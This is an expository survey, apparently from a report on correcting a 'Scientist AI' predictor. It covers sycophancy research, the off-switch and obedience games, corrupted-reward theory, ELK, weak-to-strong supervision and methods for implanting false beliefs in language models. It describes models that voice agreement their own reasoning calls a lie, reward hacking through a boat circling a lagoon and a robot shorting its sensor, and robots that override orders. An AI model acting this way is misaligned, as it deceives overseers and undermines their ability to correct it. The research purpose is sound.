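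Tang and colleagues analyzed cases in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation about whether traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning identified agreement as a lie, but the model then agreed, apparently without changing its underlying estimate.

Such failures may not carry over to a predictor, because it isn't rewarded for pleasing the user. But they do raise doubts about whether assistants are as correctable as they appear. A model that only appears to accept a falsehood may also only appear to accept a true correction, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's belief changed or only its stated answer. Asking questions that depend on the corrected claim would help, but these experiments mostly measured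 whether the model changed its direct answer.

The counts depend on the grader too. *FIGS* (2026) reports regrading the same 400 conversations with an earlier sycophancy test. The test flagged 93 conversations as sycophantic with GPT-4o as the grader and 40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 29 were flagged by both. The researchers then read 20 of the flagged conversations that their own grader had cleared. In 11 of them, the model had never given up a right answer. In the other 9, it had rightly corrected a wrong answer, so counting them as failures penalizes correctability.

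### Sorting evidence from opinion

In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model treat user pressure and relevant information differently without retraining it. They first had the model quote the parts of a message that belonged to each category. Then, while the model wrote its answer, they reduced its attention to the pressure and increased its attention to the information.

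In the test cases, the user asserted one answer and a supplied passage supported another. The method raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 44% with the unmodified model to 58%, and cut the share that matched the user's answer from 22.5% to 5.5%. In a related test, replacing the selected words with random ones removed most of the benefit.

The result offers some hope of improving both properties at once, but the benchmark rewards a model for following a passage whether or not the passage is true. When a passage conflicted with the model's original answer, the researchers had deliberately made the passage false. A model that scores well could therefore be easy to deceive with a lie written as a document. A predictor would treat both the user's opinion and the passage as testimony, and would have to estimate how reliable each is.

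### How far models depart from Bayes's rule

Acceptance rates don't show whether a model changed its estimate by the right amount, since a model may yield to a reliable speaker because it is reasoning well or stand firm because it is ignoring evidence. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to check. Researchers ask a model for its own probability estimates, use Bayes's rule to calculate the posterior that follows from them, and compare this with the posterior the model gives.

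Suppose a model's own estimates match the first village well example, in which a resident's report raises the probability of contamination from 20% to 69%. If the user is the one reporting, an answer of 95% gives the report too much weight, and an answer of 30% gives it too little. The method can't detect a model that consistently overestimates its users' reliability, though, because such a model may apply the rule correctly to bad estimates.

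*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses a different measure, the correlation between a model's updates and those that Bayes's rule predicts. Across five model families, larger and more capable models scored higher. This is the most relevant result for a predictor, because the researchers tested models that had learned only to predict text, before any training on human approval.

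A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the changes are the right size. If a model's log odds always moved half as far as they should, the correlation would still be perfect, but an operator's likelihood ratio of 99 would count as only about 10. If the starting odds against the truth were a million to one, four independent operators would raise its probability to only about 1%, instead of 99%.

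Results from three 2026 papers are less encouraging. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports that large models' estimates correlated moderately with Bayesian estimates, and that the deviations persisted even when the models were told to follow Bayes's rule. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, models can update in an approximately Bayesian way but get worse at it over long interactions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another and whether they matched a known correct posterior, and found that models generally violated Bayes's rule when updating on evidence in a prompt.

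A predictor that computed the exact posterior would weigh an operator's correction as the earlier calculations describe, but current language models don't reliably do so. Bengio and colleagues' training objective targets this problem directly, but no one yet knows how closely a real network would approach the exact posterior.

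## When the operator is sincere and wrong

Suppose an operator reads the line for the wrong well in a laboratory report and tells the predictor that a clean well is contaminated. The operator sent the message, had the authority to send it, and believes it. Neither proof of identity nor an exact posterior can reveal this mistake, so designers have to decide how much weight to give an honest but fallible person. Researchers have studied this mostly for agents, by asking when a machine should let a person overrule it.

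### When a machine should defer

In the off-switch game described earlier, a machine can act, switch itself off or propose its action to a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a machine serving a perfectly rational person never loses by proposing, however confident it is. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, whether the machine should propose depends on how often they make them.

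Take the earlier action worth either +10 or −10, but let the machine give +10 a probability $p$ above one half, and let the person make the wrong decision with probability $e$. Acting at once is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$ on average. Proposing is worth $10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$. Proposing is therefore better exactly when

$$e < 1-p$$

The machine should defer only if the person is wrong less often than it is. If the machine is 90% sure, it should defer to anyone who errs less than 10% of the time. If it is 99.9% sure, the person must err less than once in a thousand decisions.

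Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general condition. Let the machine's belief about the action's value $U$ be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The advantage of proposing over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on what the action is worth. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if overrides came at random, like lightning.

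One example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Suppose the toddler would press a stop button 40% of the time, regardless of how well the car was driving, and the car expects the trip to be worth 10. The first term is zero and the second is 4, so the car does better without offering the button.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the machine learns a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is partly rational, the machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

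Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### The same threshold in a predictor

Bayes's rule gives a goal-free predictor the same threshold. Suppose it gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability $p$, and an operator who is wrong in a share $e$ of cases contradicts it. The odds that the operator is right are

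$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{1-e}{e}$$

These odds exceed 1 exactly when $e < 1-p$, so the operator's word reverses the predictor's answer under the same condition that makes it worthwhile for the machine to defer.

A predictor can also give the operator's claim an intermediate probability. If it was 99% sure the claim was false before the operator made it, and the operator errs 5% of the time, it should now give the claim a probability of 16%. The choice is all-or-nothing only in the surrounding software, such as when a guardrail releases or withholds an answer.

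### What a system gains by not obeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person. Each possible action has features, such as a route's travel time and tolls, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them. Only the person knows the weights. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes orders a worse one. The robot can follow every order, or use the orders to infer the weights and choose the action that looks best.

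They proved that a robot that acts on its average posterior estimate of the weights does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person never errs. Over time, the inferring robot comes to follow only the orders that are best. If the person errs more often, the robot eventually gains more by inferring than by obeying, but the gain takes longer to appear because the evidence is noisier.

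The equivalent gain for a predictor is being more accurate than its operators. Suppose the predictor is wrong on 1% of claims and the operators on 5%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the predictor is right 84% of the time. If it always deferred to the operators, it could never be more accurate than they are, and its error rate would rise to 5%.

### How a wrong model reverses the verdict

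Milli and colleagues' proof assumes the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose a robot considers only time and tolls when choosing between three routes. One is quick and cheap, another is slow and expensive, and the third is halfway between them in both time and tolls. The owner orders the third because it is the only one that avoids a high bridge. No weighting of time and tolls makes that route the best of the three, so the robot never takes it, however often the owner repeats the order.

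In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still reached the maximum gain eventually. A model with too many features is therefore safer than one with too few.

The same reversal can happen in the village whose test kit can't detect the contaminant. Suppose the predictor is wrong about half the claims that depend on this kit, but assumes its usual 1% error rate applies to them too.

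| | Claims in general | Claims that depend on the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's error rate | 1% | 50% |
| Operators' error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of disagreements in which the operator is right | 16% | 95% |
| Probability the predictor gives to the operator's claim | 16% | 16% |

Copying the operators would be a mistake in general, but it would cut the error rate on the kit claims from 50% to 5%. The predictor applies the same rule in both columns because its model does not distinguish between them.

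Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to notice when its model is missing features. Their robot picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable, without using a prior. It obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out which action it would have chosen if it had inferred the weights from that order alone. With the right model, that action would almost always match the order. Frequent mismatches therefore suggest missing features, and in that case the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

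A predictor could run a similar test by counting disagreements. At the general error rates, it should expect operators to contradict about 59 of every 1,000 claims, but they will contradict about 500 of every 1,000 claims that depend on the kit. The predictor can then tell that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies with the kit or the operators. Operators would contradict it just as often if the kit worked and they had all read a mistaken memo that made them wrong about half of these wells. The robot resolves the doubt by obeying, which is sensible only if the person is more reliable than the faulty model. To find out who is wrong, the predictor needs evidence from another source, such as laboratory tests on some of the disputed wells.

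### When the operator's word is the only evidence

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for agents that learn from rewards. Each state of the world has a true reward, but the agent receives only an observed reward, which may be corrupted. In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In an imagined case, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

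"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best possible strategy would. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world that has rewards between 0 and 1 with a second world, where each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The corruption also changes, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the true reward it earns in one is the amount it misses in the other.

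A similar argument applies to a predictor whose only evidence about a set of yes-or-no claims is what operators say about them. The operators could be right about every claim in one world and say exactly the same things in a second world where every truth value is reversed. The predictor receives the same record in both worlds, so it gives the same answers. If it gets a share $s$ right in the first world, it gets $1-s$ right in the second, so it can't guarantee a better score than a coin toss. Further statements from the same operators don't help. The predictor can assume that operators are usually right, which is normally a good assumption, but it can't confirm this from their statements alone.

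Operators are unlikely to be wrong about everything, so Everitt and colleagues also considered much milder corruption, with at most two corrupted states and plentiful high rewards. Even then, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do almost as badly as possible. The state it settles on may be among the worst in another world that would produce the same observations. If any of 100 states could be corrupted, the agent could lose up to 99% of the reward it might have earned.

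This result is a warning for contextualization, which also relies on treating a signal as evidence rather than truth. The danger is smaller for a predictor, because the agent loses so much by staking everything on one state, whereas a predictor that trusts two mistaken statements among a hundred gets two answers wrong. The loss becomes large again if someone bases a major decision on one of those answers.

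### Feedback that can be cross-checked

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

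"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn every true reward if at most $q$ states give corrupted reports and each state's reward can be observed either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q=2$, five observation points are enough, because at least three of them report the truth and form a majority.

For a predictor, sources of evidence take the place of states. If at most one of the test kit, the laboratory and the clinic's illness records can be wrong about a well, then anything two of them agree on is true. Twelve readings from the same kit count as one source, and so do five operators who learned from the same faulty handbook. In the Scientist AI, factual records serve as the safe state, and the guarantee fails if any relevant record is false.

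Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than human misjudgment. A short circuit in the shower affects only what the robot perceives there, but a person keeps a false belief wherever they go. Without some limit on corruption, an agent also can't tell a world with no errors from one in which every source makes the same error. So the most useful checks on a sincere operator are those that don't depend on what operators believe, such as a new measurement or a forecast that can now be compared with the outcome.

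### Learning the judge instead of the facts

Often people can check only the easier questions. Developers might train a model on human answers to those and hope that it stays truthful on the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained why it might not. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. In their best-known example, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The camera then shows the diamond whether or not it is still there, but the model may have worked out that it is gone.

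Developers want to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" Training it to give the answers that people mark as correct could produce either of two kinds of model. A direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the camera would believe. The two score equally well when people judge correctly, but the human simulator scores better when the camera has fooled people, because their labels are then wrong. Adding such examples to the training data therefore makes a human simulator more likely.

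The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one possible way to recognize a human simulator from its internal activity. The simulator has to contain some description of human reasoning, so this activity might help another model predict what people will do. Developers could then penalize any model whose activity helped with such predictions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the camera example to language models. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. A user can ask such a model what would follow if the camera showed a diamond, but can't directly ask what would follow if a diamond were really there. Adding a web address to each document helps only partly, because someone could fake or mislabel the address. The Scientist AI is meant to overcome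 this limit by giving unobserved facts names of their own.

The problem becomes more serious when people use predictions to choose plans. If someone scores thousands of plans and picks the one with the highest score, the search favors plans whose scores are wrong. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the options that score above a threshold. In their simplest setting, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupted, this method loses at most about 6% of the attainable reward. It limits the damage from mistaken scores without requiring anyone to find them.

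### An early experiment with weak supervisors

In December 2023, a team at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weaker judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

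$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In the paper's image-recognition experiment, the supervisor labeled 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger model trained on the supervisor's labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels, or about 42%.

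The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. Across 22 language datasets, the largest student trained by the smallest supervisor recovered a median of about 25% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students typically recovered about 10%.

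The students did copy errors. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned its supervisor's mistakes, even before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

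Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error in a simpler experiment on science questions. They trained small classifiers on a language model's internal features. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly.

| Errors in the supervisor's labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Systematic and easy to reproduce | Little better than the supervisor |
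| Random, with the same overall accuracy | Much better than the supervisor |
| Systematic errors with random ones added | About as good as the supervisor without the random errors |

A predictor could probably learn to disregard an operator's occasional slips, such as reading the wrong line of a report. But if operators consistently misread a certain kind of report, the predictor would be more likely to learn the misreading.

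The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student on the language tasks, this raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. But it slightly hurt smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable. Such training could also strengthen a predictor's confident errors, because it favors the predictor's answer over the operator's whenever they differ.

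Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how often future models will copy their supervisors' mistakes. Their student models were unlikely to have learned what mistakes small language models make, whereas future models will have been trained on a great deal of text about human mistakes.

### What feedback alone can't guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one that a system itself considers most probable. They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under the training objective will give the evaluator's answer instead of the honest one, because only a system that reproduces the mistakes earns full marks.

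Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels short programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A model trained on those labels could learn to detect faults, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two models would differ only later, on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor either of these equally capable models, it may produce either one.

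The second theorem doesn't show that the bad outcome is likely, and a training method might avoid the outcome by looking inside the model or by favoring one kind of solution. The larger students in the OpenAI experiment copied fewer errors than they could have, which suggests training doesn't always favor imitation.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to the Scientist AI. The first theorem applies only partly, because no evaluator grades the predictor's answers about unobserved claims. That theorem matters most where human judgment enters the data as fact, such as when designers accept a scientific statement as verified. The second theorem applies more broadly, because a predictor that reports what people would say could fit much of the same data as an honest one.

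Bengio and colleagues, including Ward, reply to the general problem by pointing to the Explainer, which must state the unobserved claims behind an answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would make the predictor's probabilities for those claims inconsistent, which training penalizes.

This should expose some copied beliefs. If villagers say the water is clean but the clinic's records show arsenic poisoning, a predictor that adopts the villagers' view will have trouble assigning consistent probabilities. But a mistaken belief that agrees with all the records would go undetected.

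Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution, since a predictor with a hidden harmful goal would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. That argument offers little protection against sincere mistakes. The guarantee measures harm by the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. If the operators, handbooks and test kits behind the data are all wrong about arsenic in the same way, the posterior may be wrong too, and an honest predictor would repeat the mistake.

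## Privileged correction channels

A true correction can look exactly like a lie or an honest mistake, so designers may want to give operators a privileged channel, a route into the system that other people don't have and whose contents count for more than ordinary testimony. Operators can use it to change the evidence from which the predictor infers its answers, the neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the output that the surrounding software releases. Even if only real operators can use the channel, their mistakes will still get through.

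| Where the correction enters | What the operator changes | Effect on related answers | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The records the predictor learns from | They change as far as the correction bears on them | Withdraw the record and retrain |
| Weights | The trained network itself | They often change, but unevenly | Restore an earlier copy of the network |
| Output | The answer that users receive | None, unless the software passes the correction on | Delete the override |

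### Why a false factual record is hard to correct

The Scientist AI already has a privileged channel into its evidence, because factual records enter the dataset as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from such evidence, in two stages. First, the probability of the evidence $E$ rises to 1 for some reason outside the calculation, such as someone reading a dial. Then the probability of every other claim becomes its earlier probability given $E$.

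Later evidence can't undo the first stage. If $P(E) = 1$ and $F$ is any later evidence with a positive probability, then

$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{P(E \text{ and } F)}{P(F)} = 1$$

because the cases where $F$ holds and $E$ doesn't have a total probability of zero. This is why the false record "the well is clean" was beyond correction in the earlier example.

An operator who notices the mistake might try to fix it through the same channel, by entering "the well is contaminated" as a second factual record. This would make things worse. Bengio and colleagues define the correct answer to a query about a claim $y$ in a context $x$ as

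$$P_n(y \mid x) = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)}$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is the statement that every record in the dataset is true. If two records can't both be true, $D_n$ has a prior probability of zero and every answer becomes zero divided by zero, even the answer about rain in Montreal. The network would still produce numbers, but there would be no correct posterior for it to approximate.

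The contradiction may be hard to see. One person might record in good faith that two wells draw on the same water, another that the first well is clean, and a third that the second is contaminated.

The prior may also allow models in which "clean" and "contaminated" can both apply, since Bengio and colleagues' framework doesn't build in the logical relations between statements. The posterior would then exist, but it would put all its probability on those models, and the predictor would have learned something false about what the words mean.

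Even one false record makes some questions unanswerable. Suppose the dataset falsely records that the well is clean, and an operator who suspects contamination asks how likely a villager is to fall ill if the well is contaminated. The context contradicts the dataset, so the denominator is zero again and the operator can't get an answer.

### Softer ways to enter a correction

One fix is to record what an instrument displayed instead of the conclusion drawn from it. The operator would enter "the laboratory's instrument read 80 micrograms of arsenic per liter in sample 12" and leave the predictor to infer whether the well is contaminated. This record is still true if somebody swapped the samples, and later evidence can reveal the swap. But it is false if somebody mistyped the figure, so a more cautious operator might enter only that the laboratory's log contains the number 80.

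Each such weakening of the channel leaves less that could be false, but also gives up some of the channel's privilege. For example, a laboratory result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of a claim with million-to-one odds against it to only 0.1%. The operator can no longer damage the dataset with a mistake, but may also fail to correct an error that the predictor is confident about.

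Another repair is to let operators enter evidence with a probability below 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this. If an operator sets the probability of $E$ to $q$, the new probability of any other claim $A$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = q\,P(A \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose the same kit has given six clean readings at each of two wells. The predictor started with even odds that each well was contaminated and a 1% chance that the kit can't detect the contaminant. It now gives each well about a 2% chance of being contaminated.

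An operator then sets the probability that the first well is contaminated to 90%. If it is contaminated, the kit almost certainly cannot detect contamination, so its readings at the second well are not evidence and the probability that the second well is contaminated returns to 50%. If the first well is clean, that probability is 1%. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 45%, for the second well.

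The operator knew about only one well, but the correction also exposed the problem at the other. This is the main advantage of correcting the evidence. An operator's mistake spreads in the same way, though. If the kit works and both wells are clean, one misread report produces two false alarms.

Jeffrey's rule also discards whatever evidence supported the old probability of $E$, so the final probability depends only on the last entry. If one operator sets the first well's probability to 90% and another then sets it to 20%, it ends at 20%, but in the opposite order it ends at 90%.

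Designers could avoid this by having operators enter a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the existing odds and gives the same result in any order. But if an operator accidentally entered a correction with a ratio of 99 three times, the probability of a million-to-one claim would rise to 49%, as if three independent operators had agreed. Both methods also require someone to choose a number, and an operator who feels certain will want to choose one that makes the claim certain.

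Deleting the false record and retraining avoids the choice. The exact posterior becomes what it would have been if nobody had entered the record. But a network that continues training from its old weights may keep traces of the mistake. Removing them cleanly means retraining from a point before the record was added, which is expensive for a large model. Other records, such as a published map of safe wells, may also depend on the deleted one.

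The power to delete data is also a privileged channel. Someone could delete every reading that showed contamination, which would have the same effect as a water company publishing only its clean readings. Bengio and colleagues describe later datasets only as enlargements of earlier ones, which rules out both this abuse and repairing a dataset by deletion. A compromise would be to allow deletions but keep a dated note of each one, so that a later predictor could account for the gap.

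### What a small trusted sample can do

Operators could supply a small set of carefully checked data and let the predictor use it to judge everything else, instead of correcting errors one at a time. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) worked out what this can achieve when most of the data are false.

In the "semi-verified" model, a learner receives many data points. A share $\alpha$ of them are genuine, meaning independent draws from the distribution it is meant to learn about. The rest can be anything, including points that an attacker invented after seeing the genuine ones. The learner also receives a few verified points.

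If only half the data are genuine, the unverified points may not be enough to settle the answer, because they may not show which half is real. For example, half the reports from a region might give an average arsenic level of 5 micrograms per liter, while the other half might be a perfect imitation with every figure shifted upward, giving an average of 50.

The learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of them close to the truth. For estimating an average, the list's length is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so if a tenth of the data are genuine, it has roughly ten entries. This works because false data can bias the answer by more than a little only if they look different from the genuine data. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives every data point its own estimate, forces these estimates to stay close together, and removes the points that fit worst under this constraint.

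The learner then uses the verified points to choose among the candidate answers on the list. For $m$ candidates, it needs about $\log m$ verified points. If each one ruled out half the remaining false candidates, four would be enough for a list of ten, and ten for a list of a thousand.

The number of measurements operators need therefore grows more slowly than the amount of false data. If an attacker doubles the false data, the list roughly doubles in length, and the operators need about one more measurement. Accuracy still suffers, because the guaranteed error grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

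These guarantees are weaker for yes-or-no questions, the kind a predictor answers. For one standard way of learning to classify, Charikar and colleagues' general bound is no better than a learner could achieve by answering 50% every time. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a useful guarantee for threshold functions, which answer yes when a quantity passes a cutoff. The guarantee holds even if most of the crowd workers who label the data are adversaries, provided the others make only random mistakes and are right more often than not.

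Earlier work also produced fairly inaccurate lists, as *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out, so the final answer was inaccurate however well the learner chose from the list. The best accuracy achievable by combining trusted and untrusted data was still an open question.

A predictor's operators would have to ensure that the verified data is correct, and a small sample leaves little room for error. If four measurements each rule out half the candidates, a single false one can rule out the right answer.

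The verified data must also come from the same distribution as the genuine data. Operators' corrections usually don't, because people correct the errors they notice. Wells that someone complained about, for example, are not a representative sample of all wells. To benefit from these results, operators would have to test randomly chosen wells, whether or not anyone doubted the predictor's answers.

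### Writing a correction into the weights

Developers can also change a trained network directly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply this changes what a language model treats as true. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the chosen claim is true.
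2. A language model invents many kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They continue training the model on the mixture.

They compared this with giving the model the most convincing of 20 prompts and with editing the parts of the network associated with a particular fact. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims. Some, such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law", contradicted basic science. Others were subtle technical falsehoods or invented news.

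One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompts and the synthetic documents led models to use false claims in tasks like these. Editing the network usually changed one aspect of a claim but not its implications.

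The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Models given the claim in a prompt often dropped it, but models trained on documents kept most of the implanted claims, even after debating a second model that pointed out contradictions. Giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason made little difference.

Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

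The method's effect depends on how well a claim fits with the rest of what the model has learned, not on whether the claim is true. This gives some protection against absurd lies, but a true correction of a confident error may fit just as poorly. A true claim may have an advantage if other knowledge in the network supports it. For example, arsenic in the well would explain the illness in the village, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits.

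Slocum and colleagues also put 20 true and 20 false claims into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the false implants, but they missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. Such a monitor could therefore catch some false corrections but would be weakest against plausible ones, which a careful deceiver would use and an honest operator would most likely get wrong.

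A contextualized predictor should discount 40,000 invented articles because they share an origin, as it would many copied web pages. To implant the articles' claim anyway, developers would have to train the network away from the posterior, and the network would then no longer be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

### A channel for any claim

Training on a new set of documents for every correction is slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to build a reusable channel, a tag in the prompt whose contents the model would treat as its own knowledge. The researchers wanted it for safety tests that might require a model to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it. They don't recommend it for deployed models.

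Qwen3-8B was trained on thousands of claims, each placed inside the tag and followed by a document written as if the claim were true. Some of the claims were true, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. The model was then tested on tagged claims it had never seen. The main measure was how often it acted on such a claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions, this rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

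Part of the increase came from the trained model no longer naming its source. In the earlier 40-claim experiment, the original model already acted on 30% of unseen claims, but it usually cited the prompt when it did. In some answers, the trained model also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. This is a serious loss for a predictor, because contextualization is meant to preserve who said what.

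The researchers also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity as it answered. False claims in the tag produced a clear signal in the original model, but in the trained model they produced no stronger a signal than true claims did. The trained model's beliefs were still weaker than those from separate training on each claim, as it backed down more often when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said otherwise.

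The effect was hard to confine to the tag. Training at higher learning rates, which change the weights faster, made the model accept false claims even without the tag. This didn't happen at the rate the researchers chose, but false statements elsewhere in the prompt still produced a weaker internal signal than in the original model. A privileged channel built this way might therefore make a predictor less critical of ordinary testimony too.

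The model with the tag kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models with a separately implanted claim lost more of it. A mistake in the prompt is also easier to correct than one in the weights, since an operator can remove the claim.

Such a channel would be close to ideal for true corrections. But nothing in it favors true corrections over false ones, so its robustness depends entirely on what people put into it.

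### Changing the answer but not the estimate

The software around a predictor can also withhold or replace an answer after the predictor has made its estimate. The Scientist AI's guardrail withholds answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm. The user receives the message "noprediction", but the predictor's estimate remains 55%.

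The guardrail compares the risk of releasing the answer with the risk of withholding it. If $H$ is the harm, Bengio and colleagues measure the increase as

$$\Delta = \max\left\{0,\ \ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{release})}{1-P(H \mid \text{release})} - \ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(H \mid \text{withhold})}\right\}$$

where both probabilities are the predictor's own estimates, and they withhold the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a set threshold. If the risk were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the odds of harm would rise about 42-fold and $\Delta$ would be about 3.7. If the risk were already 25% without it, the odds would rise by only about 29% and $\Delta$ would be 0.25.

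This rule assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis. For example, people will go on drinking from a contaminated well if they get no warning. The guardrail also can't correct the predictor's confident errors about harm, because it shares them.

An operator's override takes effect at once, whatever odds the predictor gives. For example, the software might show the predictor's estimate of a 0.01% chance of contamination, along with a health inspector's override based on a laboratory test. Anyone can still see the original estimate, and a mistaken override takes seconds to delete.

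In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen (1992) distinguishes belief, an involuntary feeling that something is true, from acceptance, a voluntary policy of treating it as true. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. A juror may privately think a defendant is guilty but accept, for the purposes of the trial, that the prosecution hasn't proved it. Similarly, a system can act on an operator's correction while its predictor still gives the correction a low probability of being true.

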